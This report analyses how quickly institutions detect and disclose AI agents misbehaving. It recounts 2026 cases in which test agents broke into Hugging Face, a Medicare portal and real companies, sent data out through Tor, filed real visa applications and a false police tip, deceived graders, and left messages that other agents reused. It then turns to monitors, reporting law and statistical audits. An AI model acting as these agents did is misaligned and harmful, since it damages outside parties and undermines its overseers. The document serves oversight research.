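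By those numbers, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so these are not failure rates for products that people use, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would start.

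The institute took about three days to detect the problem. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had stopped every run and isolated the machines. It understood what it had seen far more quickly than OpenAI did, perhaps because it had only 122 runs to consider and the people who knew the test looked at the alert immediately.

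But the institute was also somewhat lucky. Its general network monitoring found the problem after the fact, and nothing monitored the agents' actions as they happened. An agent that had used an ordinary connection might not have set off the alert. The software developer had refused the code without the institute's help. UK AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

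One agent in this test also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. The institute has since begun searching its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

### What would have shortened the lag

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the British case with two others from that summer. He observed in *Control, ownership, perspective* that in all three, the testers set agents to work without fully monitoring them in real time.

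OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the tests involved in the incident. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That alert would have come by about 10 July, at least nine days before the actual one.

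The estimate is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but it may be optimistic. OpenAI tuned its monitoring to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and the next incident may look different. An earlier alert also helps only if people act on it. On 27 June, the responders had an alert and had found the message board, but the test continued.

A new rule at OpenAI addresses that problem more directly. When staff receive one of the most serious alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They no longer have to understand what the agents are doing before stopping them. If the rule had applied on 27 June, OpenAI would have paused that run two weeks before the breach. The pause might not have prevented the breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs, but it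 would have given staff a reason to find out what the message board was for.

The rule would have made a clearer difference on 19 July. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff had taken another 30 minutes to decide, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

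Pausing by default would let false alarms interrupt expensive research, and a company in a hurry might be tempted to classify fewer alerts as serious. Sharing information inside the company would be much less disruptive. If the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July had known what their colleagues saw in May, they would have had six days to act before the agents reached Hugging Face.

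## What incident reporting brings to light

In the summer of 2026, several teams at OpenAI each knew something about what the company's agents were doing, but nobody combined what they knew. The same thing can happen between organisations, and governments set up incident reporting to warn other companies when one has a failure.

Suppose the company with the payroll agent discovers the second administrator account. In a working reporting system, the company can use a set definition to decide whether this counts as an incident, and the law specifies who must report it, to whom and by when. An outside investigator then finds out why the agent created the account, and other companies using the agent learn what to look for. Aviation, nuclear power and healthcare already have systems like this. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied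 nine such industries to identify the choices involved in building one for AI.

Reporting cannot start until someone notices the account and recognises that it fits the definition. Deadlines usually run from discovery, so they can speed up the warning but do not make discovery happen sooner.

### What counts as an incident

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report an AI agent that breaks out of its limits, as Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script*. The existing rules come mostly from three states and the European Union.

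| Rules | What they cover | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | Reporting starts in 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Enforceable since August 2026 |
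| US federal practices | Control incidents and near misses | None | Voluntary |

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
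- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to draw out such deception don't count.

The breakouts of 2026 hurt nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. That leaves deception, the closest of the four to influence-seeking. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to deceive an imagined grader, and a regulator would also have to show that the deception had raised the risk of catastrophe. California officials said the attack did not meet their threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Fischer and Presta, writing at the end of November, knew of no breakout that clearly met it.

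A reporting threshold based on injury makes sense for chemical plants, but it is a poor way to detect influence-seeking AI. A system that gains influence by being useful may harm nobody, and so trigger no report, until it is already hard to remove.

The US federal practices, published on 16 October 2026 by the standards institute NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, have a much broader trigger. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their definitions. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the rules or safeguards its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. Examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

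The payroll agent's spare account could qualify as a control incident even though it hurt nobody, because such incidents count whether or not they affect anyone outside the developer, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. But the company would have to decide that the account was "significant", which is hard when it looks like a sensible backup. The company would also have to know why the agent created it. If someone had planted malicious instructions in the agent's material, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, so it would fall outside the definition.

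NIST, the NSA and CISA wrote their incident practices mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, rather than for those organisations' customers. The agencies ask these organisations to share what they learn with NIST and the NSA and, where appropriate, to tell the public "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Because the practices are voluntary, developers can decline to do either.

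### The European investigation

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it is unclear whether the Act required this. The Act defines serious incidents by their results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The attack arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

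It is also unclear whether the Act applies to the tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's interpretation that the rules don't apply while the model stays inside its test, but do once it gets out and affects the EU market. A court may have to decide whether that interpretation is right.

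Anthropic and OpenAI both briefed the Commission before making their July incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office found their voluntary accounts insufficient. In October, the Commission confirmed that it was investigating and had asked both companies about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It had not found that either company broke the law.

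If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can take further steps, such as evaluating a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that orders to correct problems will be more common than large fines in the first year. He thinks companies should worry most about an order to stop using a system until they can prove it complies.

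So far, Europe's vague reporting duty has achieved more than California's precise one. It has led to a report, an official judgement that the report wasn't good enough, and a demand for more. But the attack was already public when the AI Office asked about it.

### How cases surfaced

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't tell Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these dates from almost 100 pages of messages released in parliament.

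The warning then moved slowly through the government. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Services Australia took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Australia announced the breach on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

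A strict deadline would have shortened only part of the delay, because the first 54 days passed before any deadline could have started. If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within 72 hours of 12 August, the agency would have known by 15 August, 57 days after the breach instead of 83.

In May, the security company Irregular was testing how well Google's Gemini could break into a simulated organisation that shared its name with a real company. Someone had left the test connected to the internet. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected network, and in two further tests it used login details it had found online to enter real companies' systems. Irregular told Google in late July. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google confirmed the breaches in September only after The Wall Street Journal asked about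 them, though it said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities.

Google said it had not disclosed the episode because Gemini had done no damage and the company didn't regard the behaviour as misalignment, Moon (2026) reports in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security flaws and report them to the owner. This is roughly how a company would fail to recognise a reportable event. Google knew the facts but put them in a category that, in its view, didn't call for public disclosure.

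Anthropic's cases were milder. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Anthropic's models filed 20 visa applications in all, none complete enough for officials to process. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, which the police website's spam filter caught. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

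| Case | First act | Developer found out | Affected organisation told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Gemini's breaches | May | Late July | By mid-September |
| Police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Visa applications | May and August, year unclear | Late September | 8 October |

Most reports of the visa case don't say what year the applications were filed, so the delay in finding them is uncertain. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the opinion outlet PJ Media, dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. If that is right, Anthropic took more than a year to find most of them.

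None of the organisations affected in these cases raised the alarm. Anthropic and OpenAI found their cases by going back through old records after the Hugging Face attack, and Irregular told Google about the Gemini case after news of the same attack. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and test runs. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It found break-ins at three organisations, some dating back to April.

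This supports the expectation that one visible failure will lead institutions to others. But it also means the evidence of the earlier incidents had been in company records for weeks or months, and nobody found it until another company's disaster prompted a search. Anthropic first searched for incidents as serious as its known break-ins and only later looked for lesser ones. A search modelled on a known incident is most likely to find similar incidents, so it might miss an agent that gained influence in some other way.

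The cases also show little sign of long-term influence-seeking. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent in the Medicare portal had set up lasting access, and Google said Gemini stopped once it detected that it had reached real companies.

Outsiders found a different case without access to company records. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a message board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, though a spokesman wouldn't say when. Outsiders could investigate because the agents had left their messages on public pages and identified themselves.

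### What public records leave out

Manifold Security keeps a ledger of public incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. By 30 October 2026, it listed 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a median of 70 days from the first action to disclosure. Manifold sells AI security products, so it benefits if companies think the problem is serious, but the delays in the Medicare and police cases were similar.

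The true median is probably longer, because the ledger is missing the slowest disclosures of recent incidents. For example, a September incident could be in the ledger by the end of October only if someone disclosed it within two months. The median also excludes incidents that nobody ever discloses.

The disclosures often leave out information others need to protect themselves. Only 12% named the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the root cause. A company with a payroll agent could read most of these disclosures without learning whether its own agent runs on the same model.

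Even the number of incidents varies by source. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of Mitiga, another security vendor, says that four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, but that the true number, by his own count, is over 80.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Abraham, Chen and colleagues tested how far public records can be trusted to show a trend. Borrowing from the way health officials track epidemics, they divided the history of a type of incident into six phases. They then tried to identify the phases for self-driving cars using only the AI Incident Database, a public collection. California requires companies to report on such cars to its Department of Motor Vehicles, so the researchers could check the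 results against mandatory data.

They measured the match with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two sets of labels will sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The study found a kappa of 0.062, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If chance alone would make the labels match 30% of the time, for example, that kappa would mean they matched about 34% of the time.

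Experts who read the same data could identify turning points that didn't show up in the statistics, so the records had some value. But the number of incidents in a database also depends on how widely people use a technology, how late reports arrive and how much attention journalists pay. Public reports could therefore rise even if agents aren't behaving any worse.

The result concerns one technology and compares phases rather than individual incidents. Still, self-driving cars should be a favourable case for incident reporting, because a crash is easy to see and to trace to a product. Public records are likely to be a worse guide to an AI agent that quietly collects permissions.

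### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count directly. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the whole population they marked the first time.

The same arithmetic works for incidents if two channels look for them separately. Suppose developers' own reviews find 40 incidents and outside researchers find 25, with 10 on both lists. The researchers found 10 of the developers' 40, or a quarter. If they were equally likely to find any incident, their 25 must be about a quarter of all the incidents there are:

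estimated total = 40 × 25 / 10 = 100

The two lists contain 55 different incidents, because 40 plus 25 counts the 10 shared ones twice. So about 45 remain unseen.

This assumes that the channels find incidents independently, which they often don't. When one channel copies from another, the overlap is larger and the estimate is too low. Suppose the researchers learned of four of the shared incidents from the developers' announcements, so that they found only 21 by themselves, 6 of which were also on the developers' list. The estimate then rises to 40 × 21 / 6 = 140, and the number of unseen incidents rises from 45 to 85.

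The channels may also find the same incidents because some are easier to find than others. If both depend on security alerts, both will find noisy agents and miss quiet ones. If neither channel can find the quiet incidents at all, the method will give the same estimate of 100 whether there are none of them or a thousand. Because of this shared blind spot, an influence-seeking system that avoids every channel would never affect the estimate.

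The estimate can also be too high. Investigators have to recognise when two reports describe the same incident, which is difficult if most disclosures don't name the model. If they recognised only 5 of the 10 matches, they would estimate 200 incidents instead of 100. The estimate would also be too high if channels specialised in different kinds of incident, because fewer incidents would be reported through more than one channel.

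Despite these problems, the method would be more informative than a simple count. Regulators could use it if developers, customers and outside researchers kept separate lists with enough detail to identify the same incident on different lists. If regulators suspected that all the lists missed the same kinds of incidents, they would need to treat the result as a minimum.

### What fraud investigators rely on

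People who steal from their employers also try to look trustworthy, so fraud gives some idea of how long concealed wrongdoing lasts. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases for its 2024 report. A typical scheme ran for 12 months before anyone discovered it. Tips exposed 43% of the schemes, more than three times as many as internal audits did, and over half of the tips came from employees.

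These figures cover only frauds that someone eventually discovered, so the typical fraud may last longer. They are also not directly comparable with Manifold's 70-day figure, which measures time to public disclosure and includes many agents that made no effort to hide. But they suggest that the 2026 cases are a poor guide to how quickly anyone would discover a careful influence-seeker. If AI agents became as good at concealment as an ordinary embezzler, a year might be a more realistic first estimate of the time to discovery.

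Relying on tips is a problem for AI oversight. A dishonest accountant works alongside people who may notice an unexplained holiday home or an odd invoice and report it, whereas an AI agent may work mostly with other agents. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found none that alerted a human.

People at AI companies can still report what they see. The EU's AI Office has set up an anonymous inbox for engineers, contractors and other insiders, through which officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. This gives the AI Office a source of information that doesn't depend on companies choosing to disclose. It will work best for concerns staff already have, such as a manager ignoring an alert, and less well for behaviour no human has noticed.

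### The case for wider duties, and against

In a September brief, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, affected companies, government testers and the developers' own announcements, not because reporting rules worked as intended.

The most important changes for early detection are to make companies report near misses and to extend reporting to what models do during training, testing and internal use. These changes would bring most of the 2026 cases within the rules. GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on which data developers must keep. A developer would have to plan how to fix a failure, and someone would check that it fixed the failure and that other companies learned from it. Governments would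 also try out safe harbours, which protect companies from some of the legal consequences of prompt and honest reports.

OpenAI has said it would support mandatory reporting. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)).

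One objection is that wider reporting duties could produce more reports than anyone can use. Anthropic's July review covered more than 140,000 test runs. If a cautious lawyer had classed even 1% of them as near misses, that one company would have filed over 1,400 reports. An official might then miss the payroll agent's spare account among a thousand harmless reports. Grouping similar events would help, but it requires common standards, and Matias and Zhang note that these don't yet exist for AI incidents.

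Getting candid reports is another problem. A useful report explains what failed and what engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would find this just as useful. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help people learn from mistakes and punish those responsible, because people hold back if they expect a fine. American aviation keeps the two apart by letting pilots and others report problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity.

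American AI policy mixes the two. The federal practices invite companies to share control incidents voluntarily. A week earlier, after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had said that notification was not optional and that it would not tolerate late reports. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* notes that the Force named no penalties. A company can't tell whether an early, incomplete report would earn it credit or get it into trouble.

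The most important objection for detection is that requiring companies to report what they find can discourage them from looking. Anthropic and OpenAI found most of their cases through searches that no reporting deadline required, and each discovery brought them criticism. A company that searched less thoroughly would have had less to disclose. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act already gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and that reducing the burden of reporting and strengthening conflict-of-interest rules would help. They also want duties to extend beyond developers, who can't see what happens when other people run open-weight models on their own computers.

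A safe harbour would make it less risky for a company to report a discovery, but wouldn't by itself make the company search for one. GovAI's data rules might do more, because an investigator with preserved records could look for incidents that the developer had missed or preferred not to find. The Medicare breach came to light only because OpenAI still had records of what its agent had done two months earlier.

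## Influence spread over many lawful acts

The AI agents whose misbehaviour was discovered in 2026 had all done something an investigator could identify, such as breaking into a government portal or inventing a tip about a murder. An AI system can also gain influence through acts that a reviewer would approve individually, perhaps rightly. It might recommend a supplier, order the paper, turn down a job applicant and draft a rule on record-keeping. Together, these acts could still move control of a budget, a workforce or a law away from the people who are meant to have it. This is the hardest case for oversight institutions because there may never be an incident to report.

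### Loss of control without a turning point

The first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes how this could happen, starting from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A system can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is visible, but it can't learn that way to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging complaints, and a system trained on the reports would get the same reward for either.

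Christiano expected people to cope for a while by noticing these gaps, choosing better measures and restricting the worst abuses. Eventually this work would become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would hand it to systems that were themselves pursuing something measurable. He thought there might never be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether the new arrangements were any worse than corporate lobbying. The detection lag would then be hard to define, because there would be no first act to count from.

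*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system intending it. People influence these institutions partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need them. A company needs people willing to work for it, and a government needs taxpayers and officials. As AI takes over the work, this second kind of influence weakens, even if voting laws stay the same. A company may let AI choose its suppliers and screen its applicants because that is cheaper, and its competitors may then have to do the same.

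No system in the account by Kulveit and colleagues needs a hidden goal or a plan, so software that checks models' reasoning for signs of scheming would find none. Much of what they describe is therefore not influence-seeking, which is something a particular system does. But an overseer could have trouble telling the two apart, since both would leave a long record of ordinary decisions that lean slightly one way.

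Such a bias can arise by accident. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 human-written CVs from before generative AI became common, had several models rewrite them, and asked the models to judge the results. Most of the models preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own CVs.

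An employer who checked the shortlist would see good candidates with well-written CVs. A standard fairness audit wouldn't help much either, because it compares groups such as men and women, not users of different software. The difficulty was in thinking to look for the bias. Once the researchers knew about it, they could reduce it by 17% to 63% with simple changes, such as telling the model to ignore where a CV came from.

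### An invented purchasing example

Suppose that many companies use the same AI purchasing assistant. When Supplier A and a competitor make equally good offers, a fair assistant would pick each half the time, but this one picks Supplier A 52% of the time. Supplier A's ordering system works only with this assistant, so every extra order makes the assistant slightly harder to replace.

If an AI favors one supplier only when the offers are equally good, no buyer loses anything on any order, so no buyer has a reason to complain. Real models can behave similarly. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that models chose established brands almost every time when products were otherwise identical, but that this preference disappeared when the products differed in quality. Customers would find it hard to notice a bias that appears only between equally good products.

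An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the tilt if it exists (statisticians call this 80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of decisions required is:

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)]² / (0.52 − 0.50)² ≈ 4,900

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the tilt, a tilt half as large takes about four times as many decisions to detect.

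| Supplier A's share of even choices | Decisions needed | One buyer making 200 a year | 1,000 such buyers with pooled records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 4 years | 1.4 days |
| 52% | 4,900 | 24.5 years | 9 days |
| 51% | 19,600 | 98 years | 36 days |

A single buyer would probably replace the assistant or retire before finding its 52% tilt toward Supplier A. Someone with every buyer's records could find it in nine days. Over a year, the tilt would give Supplier A about 4,000 extra orders.

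The nine days depend partly on somebody being able to put the records together, and the assistant's developer may be the only party able to. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), working partly from inside Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, a rate no individual user could have established. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe signs higher than average, so a developer that relied on complaints would have missed much of the problem. But privacy rules limited the team to single transcripts, so they couldn't follow one person over months of advice, which is how this kind of influence would build up.

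The calculation also treats each purchase as independent evidence. If all the assistants run on one model and compare the same two staplers, a thousand identical answers may provide little more evidence than one.

The auditor must also know which system made each choice. Suppose only a quarter of the pooled purchases came from the tilted assistant and the rest came from fair ones. If the records labelled each purchase by assistant, the auditor would need about 36 days to collect 4,900 purchases from the tilted one. Without labels, the auditor would see only Supplier A's overall share of 50.5%, and would need about 78,000 purchases, or 143 days, to find the tilt. The auditor still wouldn't know which assistant to correct. GovAI's proposal to make agents traceable to their developers would help identify it.

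Finally, someone needs a reason to search the records. Supplier A's rival is losing orders but doesn't have the records. The developer has them, but a search could only hurt it. A regulator could search without suspecting anyone, but a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 50 of every 1,000 fair suppliers. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 1,000 suppliers to about 5%, the regulator would need about 15,000 decisions for each supplier. The pooled buyers would produce these in 27 days if each supplier had that many even choices. That is slower but still quick, so the statistics are a smaller obstacle than access and motive.

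### When the assistants change the standard

The hypothetical auditor knew that a fair share was 50%, and researchers can sometimes create an equally reliable baseline. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of the e-books in a real catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 people to choose a book from the catalogue. Because the marking was random, people choosing without steering should have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

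Researchers told a chatbot to promote the sponsored books without revealing its intention, and 40.7% of its users chose one. Only 14.6% of all its users said they had noticed any bias. Each user made a single choice, which looks the same whether or not someone has steered it. An auditor with the pooled results and a known baseline of 20% would have needed only about 35 choices to detect an effect that large.

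Outside such experiments, the fair share is often unknown. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in about 75% of the recommendation lists, usually in first place. The researchers declined to call this a bias, because nobody can say how often a good adviser should recommend AI. They could demonstrate bias only where they could check the models' answers against official records. On average, the models overestimated salaries by 11% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. All 11 were biased in the same direction, so an auditor who used other models as the baseline would have missed the part of the error they shared.

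More data does not solve this problem. With a year of pooled purchases, the hypothetical auditor could measure Supplier A's share to within about 0.2 percentage points, but that precision would not help if experts disagreed by two points about what the share should be.

The usual share can also change suddenly for innocent reasons. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that replacing a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release moved substantial market share between products and switched the model's preference from the bottom row of a page to the top row. In the same study, another AI rewrote sellers' product descriptions to appeal to the AI shoppers, which raised the products' market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points. These effects are larger than the hypothetical two-point tilt, so an auditor who found a shift of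 that size would have several harmless explanations to rule out.

The baseline fails more seriously if the assistants influence what counts as a good choice. Suppose that Supplier A's extra orders bring it more customer reviews and a longer delivery record. When the companies ask the assistants to help write their purchasing policy, the assistants sensibly recommend giving weight to both. Three years later, Supplier A should get 60% of the orders under the policy, and it does, so an auditor who compares the two figures will find no tilt.

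AI shoppers may be especially prone to this because they react strongly to simple cues. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that a better rating shifted people's choices by about 5 percentage points and those of OpenAI's o4 Mini by 81. Customer ratings are often a poor guide to a product's quality. If most purchases went through agents like this, suppliers would have a strong incentive to improve their ratings instead of their products, and the agents' preference would start to look like the market's judgement.

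Kulveit and colleagues recognise the same difficulty for society as a whole. They propose ways to measure how much influence people still have, but if the economy, culture and government all change together, there may be no outside reference point for comparison.

Auditors can partly overcome this problem with experiments. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, collected 19,200 answers from three AI search services and found that they cited the most popular brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. This could have been favouritism, or the popular brands could have been better. The researchers then gave models the same product page under its real brand and under an invented one. The page ranked lower under the invented brand, and its merits couldn't explain the difference because the content was the same.

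The purchasing auditor could likewise swap the suppliers' names on thousands of identical offers, without waiting for real purchases. That would reveal a preference for Supplier A's name even after three years, if the assistant behaved the same way in tests. But it wouldn't show whether delivery records deserved so much weight in the policy. To judge that, the companies would need people who still buy without the assistant, or at least a copy of the standards they used before adopting it.

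### Institutions that look for patterns

Competition authorities already look for wrongdoing that is invisible in any single transaction. When companies secretly agree who will win a public contract, each bid can look normal. The authorities therefore use screens, which are statistical tests for patterns that honest bidding rarely produces.

A common screen for bid rigging measures how close together the bids are. The Swiss competition authority, in a note for the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022), reports that rigged bids vary less than competitive ones. The authority measures this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. Bids of 900,000, 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 francs have a coefficient of 10%, while bids of 1,000,000, 1,020,000 and 1,040,000 francs have a coefficient of about 2%. Bids as close as the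 second set might be innocent on one contract, but the same pattern across a hundred contracts would deserve an explanation.

A Swiss bid-rigging case is a good precedent for finding a pattern spread over many individually acceptable acts. In *Screening for Bid Rigging*, Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2018) applied a combination of screens to road-building contracts, with no prior information about collusion. They were looking for a cartel that might involve only some of the firms and some of the contracts, which many of the usual tests fail to detect. The screens isolated a group of suspicious firms, and the Swiss competition authority opened an investigation and penalised them in 2016.

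Aaltio, Buri and colleagues (2023) tested two other screens on two known Nordic asphalt cartels. One correctly rejected competitive bidding in both markets, while the other found a significantly higher probability of collusion in only one. Two cartels are too few to rank the screens, but if a screen can miss a known cartel, a clean result in an unexamined market is weak evidence that there is no collusion.

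Authorities have also relied heavily on confessions to detect cartels. Many offer leniency to the first member that reports a cartel, and Competition Policy International's *Does a Drop in Cartel Decisions Highlight Shifting Patterns of Engagement* describes leniency applications as traditionally one of the most important means of detection. Applications fell by 64% between 2015 and 2020, from an average of 12 per jurisdiction to 4.4. A biased AI purchasing assistant has no fellow conspirators who might confess, and if nobody intended the bias, authorities have no one to offer leniency to.

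A suspicious pattern may not be enough to act on. Prosecutors dropped a criminal cartel case over a US$1.8 billion share placement because they thought the evidence against the banks was unlikely to produce convictions, according to Competition Policy International. Investigators in a cartel case at least know they have to prove an agreement between competitors, but no comparable offence covers thousands of reasonable purchases that happen to favour one side.

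Sudden changes also make screens more effective. According to an OECD summary of one expert's advice, prices tend to rise gradually while a cartel is forming and collapse when it ends. Influence that grows slowly and never ends would not produce such a collapse.

Financial markets offer a closer parallel to the problem of the moving standard. Oxera (2018), an economics consultancy, cites the London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, as a case in which screening detected manipulation. LIBOR was calculated from banks' own estimates of their borrowing costs, and lenders worldwide used it as a reference for other interest rates. Banks that manipulated their estimates were thus distorting the baseline. Outsiders could check LIBOR against other market prices that partly reflected the banks' borrowing costs. An auditor of AI assistants would similarly need evidence from a source the assistants hadn't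 shaped.

### Whether ordinary remedies would be enough

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list slow, widespread harms among the risks of AI, including inequality, concentrated power, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding. They say these matter far more than catastrophic misalignment if AI is a normal technology. But they attribute these harms to people and organisations using AI for their own interests. On this view, if an assistant favours Supplier A, the most likely reason is that somebody is being paid. The remedies are then familiar, such as transparency rules, more competition between AI companies, and several regulators instead of one.

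This is a strong answer when someone profits from the bias. Investigators can trace the payments, and the losing supplier has a reason to sue. A regulator can also order a developer to treat equal offers equally without first establishing whether the model had a goal. Competition also helps detection, because a buyer who uses assistants from different developers can compare their choices. If only one favours Supplier A, the others provide a rough baseline.

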